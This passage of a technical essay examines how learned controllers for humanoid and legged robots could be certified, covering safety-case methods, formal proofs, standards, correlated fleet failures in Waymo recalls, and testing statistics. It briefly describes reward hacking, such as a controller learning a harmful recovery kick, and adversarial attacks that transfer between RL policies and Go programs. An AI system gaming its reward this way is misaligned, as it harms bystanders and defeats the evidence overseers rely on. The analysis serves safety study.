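The controller passed the general tests but failed two of its three requirements in the harder runs, so the team would have to return to the third stage. This supports having a separate verification team, though 57.6% and 60.2% are both close enough to 60% that chance could explain either result.

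The figures for the unsafe zones are averages, but the requirement limited the time in each mission. If a fifth of the missions spent 40 steps in the zones and the rest spent 10, the average would be 16 and the controller would appear to pass, even though one load in five was at risk.

A deeper limit comes from the first stage, where AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as correct and expects the wider safety process to justify them. If nobody has written a requirement about bystanders, a controller that kicks can pass all six stages. Imrie and colleagues do ask verifiers to look for reward hacking, in which a controller scores well through unwanted behaviour, such as a vehicle that has learned to drive everywhere in reverse. But somebody has to watch how the vehicle drives, as well as whether it arrives, to spot this.

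The demonstration vehicle is also very different from a humanoid. It exists only in simulation, so the simulator matches it perfectly, and it has wheels, so it can stop without falling over. Imrie and colleagues plan a version on a physical wheeled robot. They also cite a 2024 safety case for a learned component on the QCar, a small model car, which applied three of the six stages after the component was finished.

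### What a proof covers

Tests cover some situations, while a proof can cover every situation in a defined set. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe the common aim of formal verification as follows:

$$\text{for every } s_0 \in I, \quad \tau(\pi, s_0) \text{ satisfies } \varphi$$

Here $I$ is a set of starting states, $\pi$ is the controller, $\tau(\pi, s_0)$ is the run starting from $s_0$, and $\varphi$ is a requirement written in a formal language. Such a language has operators such as "always" and "eventually", so a requirement might be that the foot is always slower than 1.5 metres per second when a person is within reach.

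A tiny invented network shows how this works. It receives the strength of a shove, $x$, between 0 and 1, and outputs a leg speed:

$$v = 2\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 0.5)$$

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is a common building block of neural networks. The leg speed rises to 1 metre per second at $x = 0.5$ and stays there, so it never exceeds a limit of 1.5. A computer can try to prove this by calculating the range of each term. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between −1 and 0, so the total lies between −1 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the limit, because the calculation does not account for both terms depending on the same $x$. If the computer splits the range of $x$ into quarters and repeats the calculation on each, the highest bound falls to 1.5 and the proof succeeds.

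One input needed four pieces. Splitting each of the 1,050 inputs of the controller that Wu and colleagues describe into four would give 4^1,050 pieces, a number with 633 digits. Real verification tools use much more sophisticated methods, with tighter shapes than simple ranges, such as polynomials that follow the network's output, but the number of pieces still grows in the same way.

The robot also runs in a loop. The network's output moves the legs, which changes the next sensor readings, so any looseness in the bounds carries into the next cycle. If this looseness widened the range by 10% per cycle, the range would be about 117 times as wide after one second at fifty cycles per second, and it would include falls and kicks that the robot could never produce. According to Manganaris and colleagues, methods of this kind have succeeded mostly on small simulated systems, such as moving masses,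 quadrotor drones and simplified cars. Many of the tools handle only feedforward networks of modest depth, with no internal memory.

Another approach, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, treats the controller and the disturbances as opponents in a game and calculates the states from which the controller can always win. Its traditional form needs a grid over all possible states. A cart on a rail has two dimensions, position and speed, so a grid with ten points per dimension has 100 points. A robot with twelve joints has about 36 dimensions, including the position, orientation and motion of its body, so the same grid would need about $10^{36}$ points. Researchers now train neural networks to approximate the solution, which makes larger problems possible but weakens the guarantee.

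Certificate functions avoid the grid. The best known is a Lyapunov function, $V(s)$, which is zero when the robot stands in balance and positive otherwise. If $V$ falls at every step from every state in a region, the robot always returns to balance from there. Engineers can train a second network to serve as $V$, but a network that meets the condition at a million sampled states may violate it at states in between, so they need another program to check the whole region. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) presents an exact check of this kind. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also verifies its functions formally, but leaves systems with many dimensions to future work.

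A proof of stability would not rule out the kick, because the kick restores the robot's balance and so $V$ falls, as the proof requires. To exclude the kick, somebody has to write a separate requirement about leg speed, and again they can do that only if they have thought of the hazard.

Formal requirements can also be wrong. Imrie and colleagues checked a simplified mathematical model of their vehicle as well as running tests. In the printed definitions, code 2 stands for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but the requirements set the probability of code 2 at 0.6 or more and that of code 3 at 0.1 or less. Read literally, they require the vehicle to crash in most of its missions. This is presumably a misprint, since the reported results make sense only with the codes swapped, but a program that checks formulas cannot detect it.

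Verifying and certifying controllers for legged robots "remains an open problem", according to Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*. The applications they mention concern navigation, where researchers used barrier functions to guide a two-legged robot and reachability analysis to reduce safety violations by a four-legged one. They see a substantial gap between what legged robots can do in practice and what anyone can formally guarantee about their behaviour. *SafeMind* (2026) reports that learned controllers for four-legged robots seldom include formal guarantees and may break limits on torque or foot clearance outside their training conditions.

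Size is only part of the difficulty of certifying a learned controller. Frey and colleagues note that walking controllers are far smaller than language models, which makes them look like promising candidates for proof, and they may eventually turn out to be. For now, the properties that are easiest to prove about a network on its own, such as a maximum output, are ones an engineer could enforce with a line of code that runs after the network.

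### Why a proof may not hold for the robot

A proof about a run needs a model of the robot as well as the network. Suppose that the robot's lean, $x$, grows by 10% in each control cycle if nothing opposes it, and the controller removes 20% when the motors deliver their full strength:

$$x_{t+1} = (1.1 - 0.2\,m)\,x_t$$

Here $m$ is the fraction of full strength that the motors deliver. At full strength the lean shrinks by 10% in every cycle, which proves that the modelled robot always recovers. The proof is correct for that robot, but it doesn't cover one with a hot motor that delivers only 40%. In that case the lean grows by 2% per cycle, and a lean of 3 degrees becomes 8 degrees within a second.

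A better proof would cover a range of motor strengths. At every strength between 70% and 100%, the lean shrinks by at least 4% per cycle, so the robot recovers. Training with domain randomisation also covers a range, but it only raises the average result, while the proof holds at every point. The proof still doesn't cover a motor at 40%.

A real walking robot has many more such numbers, and some are hard to express as a range. Feet slip, stick and bounce, and loads shift. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* covers systems whose motion a second neural network approximates, so its proofs are about the two networks, and someone still has to show that the second one matches the real robot. Frey and colleagues note that even defining a safe state is hard when the robot can observe only part of its situation. The requirement about a person within reach is easy to write down, but a controller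 without cameras has no input that corresponds to "person".

Manganaris and colleagues expect researchers to accept less certainty so that they can handle larger networks and more realistic models, for example by proving that a robot is safe with a stated probability over a short period. That seems sensible, but a certificate based on such a result would be closer to a very thorough test than to a proof in the everyday sense.

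### Where certification stops today

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines how far existing safety standards cover industrial humanoid robots. The Siemens researchers had a Unitree G1 humanoid move a one-inch cube between two stations in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. If a person crossed a light curtain on the open side, a safety-rated computer sent the robot a wireless stop command.

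Standards for machine control treat such a stop as a chain. One part detects the person, the next decides what to do and the last acts. Engineers estimate how often each part fails dangerously and add the figures. In a conventional Siemens emergency stop, the last part is a pair of monitored switches that cut the power:

| Part of the chain | Conventional stop (dangerous failures per billion hours) | Humanoid |
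|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0.9 | Can be calculated from component data |
| Decide | 5.0 | Can be calculated from component data |
| Act | 1.45 | No established figure |
| Total | 7.35 | No total |

The failure rates in the conventional chain add up to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours. On the humanoid, cutting the power would make the robot fall, so the last part of the chain consists of a radio message, an ordinary onboard computer and the robot's balancing controller. No one has established a failure rate for that controller, so the chain's total failure rate can't be calculated. The same would be true of a hand-written balancing controller that nobody outside the manufacturer could examine.

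When the researchers interrupted the connection in 12 trials, using four kinds of interruption, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. That is encouraging, but 12 successes can't show that dangerous failures happen only a few times per billion hours. The stopping time also depends on where the robot is in its stride, because a robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall.

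The longer the robot takes to stop, the farther away the curtain must be. Ding and colleagues put the longest response at about 1.1 seconds, most of it the robot's own stopping time. For a person walking at the standard 1.6 metres per second, the curtain would have to be nearly 1.8 metres from the robot, which is more than the shorter side of the work area. If the radio link takes the full 192 milliseconds its timer allows, the distance grows to about 2 metres. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, which would increase the distance further.

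### What the standards cover

TR 5469 distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and in designing safety functions. Most plans for containing a learned controller fall under the second use. But if the safety system relies on the controller to stop or kneel, the controller becomes part of the safety function and falls under the first, which requires much stronger evidence.

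ISO/IEC TR 5469 sets no requirements. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional-safety standards do not currently cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The report sorts AI technologies into classes and usage levels to indicate how far existing standards can apply. Its methods concern guards and protective devices, not the design of an inherently safe machine, so it offers little help to a manufacturer who wants to show that a controller inherently moves a robot gently.

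A successor, TS 22440, is meant to be more binding in form. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. *Artificial intelligence* from BSI, the British standards body, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains examples. Comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

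The robot standards are organised around the machine. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. Ding and colleagues point out that its methods for working near people assume a robot is safe once it has stopped or lost power. ISO 13482 covers robots outside industry. Its 2014 edition applies to personal-care robots and lists incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard. The revision extends the standard to service robots in general.

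ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. It covers robots that need active control to stay upright, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by an operator. Both limits would seem to exclude the remotely operated humanoid that reportedly kicked a child in June 2026. A second part will cover how companies install these robots for particular jobs.

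| Document | Stage | Learned behaviour | Physical effects of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | Yes, in or around safety functions | Only through the safety function |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Part 3 a committee draft in April 2026 | Yes, with requirements in Part 1 | Only through the safety function |
| ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025 | Not specifically | Yes, for industrial robots |
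| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a revision for service robots | Only as wrong autonomous decisions | Yes, outside industry |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Not mentioned in its scope | Yes, including loss of balance |

A robot standard that limits the force of a blow applies to the kick whether or not a network learned it, so an assessor can measure the blow without understanding 700,000 weights. But the assessor has to provoke the kick first, and a force limit doesn't help find the shove that triggers it. The AI documents deal better with training and testing, but they aren't about legged robots. For road vehicles, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, from 2024, comes closer to combining the two approaches. It covers the whole life of an AI component in a car, including the evidence for a safety argument. According to Ding and colleagues, no dedicated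 standard yet governs how an industrial humanoid stops.

### When the weights change

All this evidence applies to only one set of weights. In the tiny network above, suppose retraining changes the first 2 to 2.2. The highest leg speed becomes 1.2 metres per second, still well below the limit. But the calculation with quarters now gives a bound of 1.7, so the old proof fails. Using eighths lowers the bound to 1.45, and the proof succeeds again. The retrained controller was safe, but confirming that required redoing the work.

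In a full-size network, retraining shifts many weights at once, so a change meant for wet ramps can alter the response to a shove on a dry floor. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification, because the behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers examined. Freezing the weights between releases avoids this drift, but each release still needs its own evidence.

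Parts of a safety case remain valid after the controller is updated. The list of dangerous movements, the claim about foot speed, the assumptions about the floor and the comparison between simulated and real legs don't depend on the controller's weights, but test results and proofs do. A manufacturer could therefore keep the structure of the argument and rerun the tests automatically, which takes little effort in simulation and much more on real robots.

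There is no agreed rule for how much to repeat. The closest is the loop in the York method, where the team returns to an earlier stage after a failure, keeps the existing documents and works forward again. Imrie and colleagues describe this for development, not for a fleet already in use. Repeating the independent test also raises a problem. Once the developers know that their vehicle failed near the obstacle, they will train it near the obstacle, so passing the same 250 runs the second time is weaker evidence than passing them the first time. The verification team would need new scenarios for each release.

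Smaller changes might preserve more evidence. Manganaris and colleagues describe methods for network repair, which locate the parts of a network responsible for a fault and retrain only those. Researchers have mostly used these methods on networks that classify, generate content or choose from a short list of actions. The methods would need further development for a controller in a moving robot, where a small change in one command alters all the robot's later movements.

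Retesting also takes time, during which the fleet keeps its old fault. In the earlier example of 1,500 robots and a trigger that arises once in 100,000 hours, each extra month of testing would allow about 1.8 additional dangerous events. The extra month is probably worth it if those events are stumbles, but if they are kicks, the manufacturer may have to limit the robots' leg speed or take them out of service until the new evidence is ready.

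## Do robots that share a controller fail together?

If a shared controller makes ten thousand robots lurch when a foot slides on a metal grating, each robot lurches when it happens to slide, which may be months after the others. By contrast, digital clocks with the same leap-year mistake all show the wrong date on the same morning, because they all reach 29 February at once.

People use "failing together" for two separate claims. The first is that every robot fails whenever it meets the trigger, which follows fairly directly from shared weights. The second is that many robots fail at the same moment, which also requires something to bring the trigger to many robots at once, such as a storm, a power cut, an overnight update or a server that the whole fleet relies on.

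### The same average, very different days

Suppose that a fleet has 10,000 robots and that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring someone on any given day. The average is one injury a day, however the failures are related. How much the daily number varies depends on their correlation:

$$\text{variance} = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

Here $N$ is the number of robots, $p$ is each robot's daily chance of injuring someone, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two robots' failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always happen on the same days. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far a day's number typically lies from the average.

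| Correlation | Average injuries per day | Standard deviation | A pattern that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Between zero and three injuries on nearly every day |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | About 100 injuries on one day in 100, and none on the others |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 injuries on one day in about 27 years |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between each pair of robots adds up in a fleet of this size, which contains about 50 million pairs. The pattern in the middle row would arise if some condition occurred on one day in 100 and gave every robot only a 1% chance of injuring someone that day.

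The total harm is the same in all three rows if nobody corrects the fault. Normally somebody would, so the timing of the failures matters a great deal. If the robots fail independently, the first injury comes within a day or two, and engineers can start on a repair while nearly all the harm is still avoidable. There is no such early warning when one trigger makes all the robots fail at once. The argument that large fleets find faults early therefore holds only if failures are spread out in time.

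A clean record is also less reassuring when failures are correlated. Both fleets have the same average injury rate, but the fleet with independent failures has less than one chance in 1,000 of going a week without an injury, while the fleet with the common trigger has a 69% chance of going ten years without one.

The bottom row is an extreme case, since 10,000 robots seem unlikely to all be shoved, or all encounter a wet floor, on the same day. Driverless cars are the best source of records on what happens in practice.

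### The same mistake in different cars

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind hit the pickup, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*. Quartz reported that a second Waymo hit the same pickup a few minutes later. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

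This is close to an experiment on whether copies repeat a mistake, because two cars, each with its own sensors, misjudged the same odd object. In a statement carried by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo said the mismatch between the two trucks' directions caused the car to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly. Presumably the software expected the pickup to move in the direction it faced. Waymo corrected the software and recalled 444 vehicles. The evidence would be even stronger if we knew how many other Waymos had passed the pickup safely.

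Other faults caused the same kind of accident over a much longer period. Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times between 2022 and late 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025). That is roughly one collision every two months in a fleet that grew to more than 1,500 cars.

Cars in a fleet can share a map as well as driving software. Waymo's recall covered both after one of its cars struck a utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*.

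In April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove in. Within the day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive in wet weather while it worked on a permanent fix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect as slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. Waymo estimated that all of the vehicles had the defect, so one car's accident revealed a problem with the whole fleet's software.

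The failures in the construction-zone recall were clustered in time. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes one car that drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway roadworks in Phoenix on 11 April, and five such events on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Thirteen independent failures would almost never fall on just three days. These probably did because cars that use the same freeway on the same day pass the same cones. After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced better ways to handle closures, but those measures didn't prevent the events in May.

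| Recall | Vehicles | Events Waymo described | Cause Waymo gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup (2024) | 444 | Two collisions, minutes apart | Wrong prediction of the pickup's movement |
| Gates and chains (2025) | 1,212 | 16 collisions from 2022 to late 2024 | None |
| School buses (2025) | 3,067 | 12 citations in about seven weeks | A changed method of predicting what other road users intend |
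| Flooded roads (2026) | 3,791 | One car drove into floodwater | None |
| Construction zones (2026) | 3,871 | 13 entries on three days | Giving priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both |

Reinforcement learning does not appear in any of these causes. Waymo left the cause field blank on the forms for its three latest recalls, so the explanations for school buses and construction zones come from its descriptions of the defects. A "method for predicting" other road users could be a retrained neural network or a few lines of hand-written code. The recalls are good evidence about copied driving software, whether it was learned or written by hand.

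### Passing school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove on too early. Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* cites a case in Austin in which a student was still in the road.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the behaviour to a combination of two features, each of which seems sensible on its own. The cars were already designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet had by mid-September, changed how they predicted what other road users were about to do. After the update, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way. The car then moved off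 to clear the road, passing the bus's extended stop sign. The older feature had not caused this problem before the update.

Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November it installed a correction in all 3,067 vehicles.

Austin's school district, which has cameras on all its buses, had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars by the middle of January. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the latest four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, all well after every car had the correction. The district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test in early December. Two or three more violations followed, according to the district's transport director in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

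In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that its cars had improved significantly and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for the summer during part of that period.

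Either the correction was incomplete, or several different faults produced the same behaviour. At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the violation of 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on.

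The fault described in the recall also doesn't fit some earlier violations well. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations, counting from May 2025. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. Austin's transport director said that some cars hadn't stopped before reaching the bus, whereas Waymo's recall concerned cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then went on. Similarly, if a robot manufacturer corrects one trigger for a kick, other triggers may remain.

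The school bus violations also show how much the answer depends on what we call the trigger. Waymo's safety chief told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If we assume 2,000 a week for twenty weeks, the 33 violations that Austin and Atlanta recorded amount to fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. The true share must be higher, since nobody recorded every violation and some of those encounters may have been with buses that weren't loading. But the cars clearly didn't fail every time they met a stopped school bus, so the trigger must have been narrower, such as particular positions and movements of the bus that led to a wrong prediction.

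The claim that every copy fails whenever it meets the trigger is therefore less informative than it sounds. If we define the trigger precisely enough, the claim is almost true by definition. People near the robots need to know how often the full set of conditions occurs, and shared weights don't determine that.

An incident involving one car can justify a conclusion about other cars that run the same software, whereas one bad driver would not justify the same conclusion about other drivers. NHTSA opened its first inquiry in October 2025 after a media report of a single incident in Atlanta. Because the cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened elsewhere.

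An assistant chief of the Austin school district's police compared Waymo with human drivers. About 98% of the drivers ticketed for passing a school bus in the first semester didn't get a second ticket, while Waymo had 24. This is a little unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets far more buses than one person does, and violations per encounter would be a better measure. But he had a point about learning, because a ticket given to one car should have changed the behaviour of all of them, and for months it didn't reliably do so.

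### When the lights went out in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing with the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as a person should. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote human assistant that it can go, and waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to rise far above the usual number, the answers slowed down, and cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

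Such a system can fail suddenly when requests increase. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 18 requests a minute come in, the wait is usually short. If the number rises by a third, to 24, the queue grows by four cars a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a new request takes six minutes to reach an assistant. Every car has followed its instructions and would have been answered promptly if the others hadn't also asked for help.

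So the cars could stop together even if each one handled dark lights correctly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The shared cause of failure was the confirmation requests, which had suited a small fleet but not a large one. The company says it set them up out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

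The stalled cars may also have made things worse for one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. He points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that somebody may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A humanoid that kneels in a narrow aisle whenever it is unsure could similarly hold up the robots behind it.

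The number of stops overstates the problem. Waymo notes that the count includes ordinary delays in heavy traffic, and that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, appears to have confused stops with cars when it described over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, since only 829 were in the area. SFCTA also counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car.

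But some of the consequences were serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of their call time on hold. The hotline was another resource that all the cars shared and that ran short at the same time.

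Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to notify its cars of local power outages. Neither measure changes how a single car behaves on an ordinary day.

More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze in traffic in Wuhan, China, in April 2026 after what The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) calls a system malfunction. This may be an even clearer case of simultaneous failure. A failed server or data connection would explain why they all stopped at once, but that is a guess.

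Robots that balance with a network stored on board don't need a remote server to stay upright, but their fleets may still depend on a shared scheduler, map, building-wide camera system or team of human helpers. The record of driverless cars suggests that a manufacturer worried about many robots failing at once should examine these shared services at least as carefully as the network's weights.

### Would different controllers help?

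A manufacturer might keep all its robots from failing together by giving them different software. Suppose that the 10,000 robots run four controllers in equal numbers. Each controller has its own trigger, which arises on one day in 10,000 and makes each of its 2,500 robots injure one person. About once every seven years, 2,500 people would be injured in a day, instead of 10,000 in a day every 27 years. The average would still be one injury a day. Having smaller disasters more often is worthwhile mainly because an early one gives engineers the chance to check the other robots. However, the manufacturer has to test four controllers instead of one.

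Using different controllers can help more inside a single robot. If two controllers calculate each movement and the robot stops when they disagree, a dangerous movement gets through only when both are wrong in the same way, which would be extremely rare if their errors were independent.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

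Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about seven in 10,000 tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same mistake in the geometry. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures in the same unusual situations.

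Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this should happen. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a newly written program fails on input $x$. Two programs written separately both fail with probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(x)^2] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\theta(x)]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta(x))$$

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose that 99% of inputs never cause a failure and the other 1% each cause one program in ten to fail. A single program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail once in a million inputs, but they both fail once in 10,000 because their failures are concentrated in the same 1% of inputs.

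Diversity still helped considerably in the experiment. From the published counts of joint failures, we can calculate that a majority vote of three versions would have failed, on average, about 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed over 600 times less often.

Separately trained controllers should have the same problem, and sometimes a worse one. Suppose engineers run the same training twice from different random starting weights. The two controllers will differ in many small ways, but both will probably learn the invented recovery kick, because the reward function favours it and the simulator contains no people. For that trigger, $\theta$ is close to 1, and a second training run adds hardly any protection. Changing the reward function or the simulator would help more, because they cause the fault.

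The clearest experiments on this come from games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train controllers to play four Atari games. They calculated tiny changes to the screen image that made one controller play badly, then showed the altered images to other controllers. Those controllers also played worse, whether they had started from different random weights or been trained with a different algorithm, though the effect was usually smaller.

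Separately trained Go programs can share a weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to defeat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a threat that KataGo fails to detect until too late. The same opponent also won a small share of its games against two other strong programs trained by different teams, although it had never practised against either.

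Researchers found these weaknesses by searching hard for them, and normal warehouse work involves no such search. Playing Go is also very different from controlling a walking robot. Still, the Go result is evidence against the idea that separate training makes failures independent. Different teams had trained the programs with their own computers and code, yet the programs shared a blind spot. The other programs resisted most of the attacks, however, so a second controller from another team would provide some protection.

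### Differences between individual robots

Even robots with identical weights aren't identical machines. Suppose that a controller kicks whenever the measured speed at which the body tips exceeds 1 radian per second. Each robot's gyroscope is slightly off, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 0.05. Now give the same shove to 10,000 robots:

| True tipping speed (radians per second) | Robots that kick |
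|---|---|
| 0.8 | Almost none |
| 0.9 | About 230 |
| 1.0 | About 5,000 |
| 1.1 | About 9,770 |
| 1.2 | Almost all |

When a shove is close to the strength that triggers the kick, small differences between the robots determine which ones kick. After a much harder shove, these differences hardly matter, and nearly all the robots kick. The differences also make a few robots kick after a shove that the average robot would handle properly. Those kicks could hurt someone standing nearby, but they can also alert engineers to the problem before the rest of the fleet is shoved harder.

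Whether machines with the same controller fail together also depends on what each has been doing. Tesla's faulty 2021 braking update caused trouble only in cars that woke from a particular standby mode, so most cars that received it apparently drove normally.

This variety has limits. Robots from one production batch may have the same miscalibration, and if robots started work on the same day, their knee joints wear at a similar rate. Better quality control also makes a manufacturer's robots more alike.

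Domain randomisation also makes robots behave more alike, because it trains a controller to work on machines that differ. A recovery kick learned this way works with a weak motor, a heavy body or a slippery floor. In the AgiBot experiments with Collective Experience Learning, skills carried over to two robots that had supplied no training data, and a harmful habit could presumably carry over just as well. Differences that would confine a clumsy fault to some robots may therefore do little to confine a well-practised one.

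## Can tests find the fault before release?

A fault that nearly every robot in a fleet shares does the least harm if engineers find it before release. The obvious test is to run some robots for a long time and watch what they do. If nothing goes wrong, engineers can use simple statistics to put an upper limit on how common the fault can be.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose that a dangerous event happens at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$, and setting this to 5% gives:

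$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the fault doesn't appear in $n$ hours of testing, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below $3/n$ per hour. If the true rate were $3/n$, only about one such test in 20 would finish without the fault appearing.

Showing that a controller causes fewer than one event per million hours takes 3 million hours of operation without an event. Boston Dynamics' internal fleet of Spots, which walks about 2,000 hours a week, would need about 29 years to reach that total. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would reach it in about eight weeks, but those robots would already be working among people.

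| Rate to rule out | Clean hours needed | Test fleet, 2,000 hours a week | 10,000 robots, 2,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 11 days | 80 minutes |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 2.9 years | 5.5 days |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 29 years | 8 weeks |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 29,000 years | 150 years |

Even at one event in a million hours, a fleet of 10,000 robots would have 20 events a year. A controller also has to be much better than this limit to be likely to pass. It would need a true rate of about one event in 28 million hours to have a 90% chance of running for 3 million hours without one.

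The calculation assumes that an hour of testing carries the same risk as an hour of use. But eight weeks of testing in summer will include no icy loading ramps, however many robots are running. Even a demanding test can miss conditions that matter. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), humanoid controllers trained with domain randomisation walked on uneven and slippery laboratory floors, but all of them fell on rough terrain in a later test. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices each event, but a kick that hits nobody may go unrecorded.

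Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how far testing can support the claims that engineers make for critical software. Their examples included passenger aircraft, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They asked how likely a program is to run for another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure. For somebody who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the answer is:

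$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

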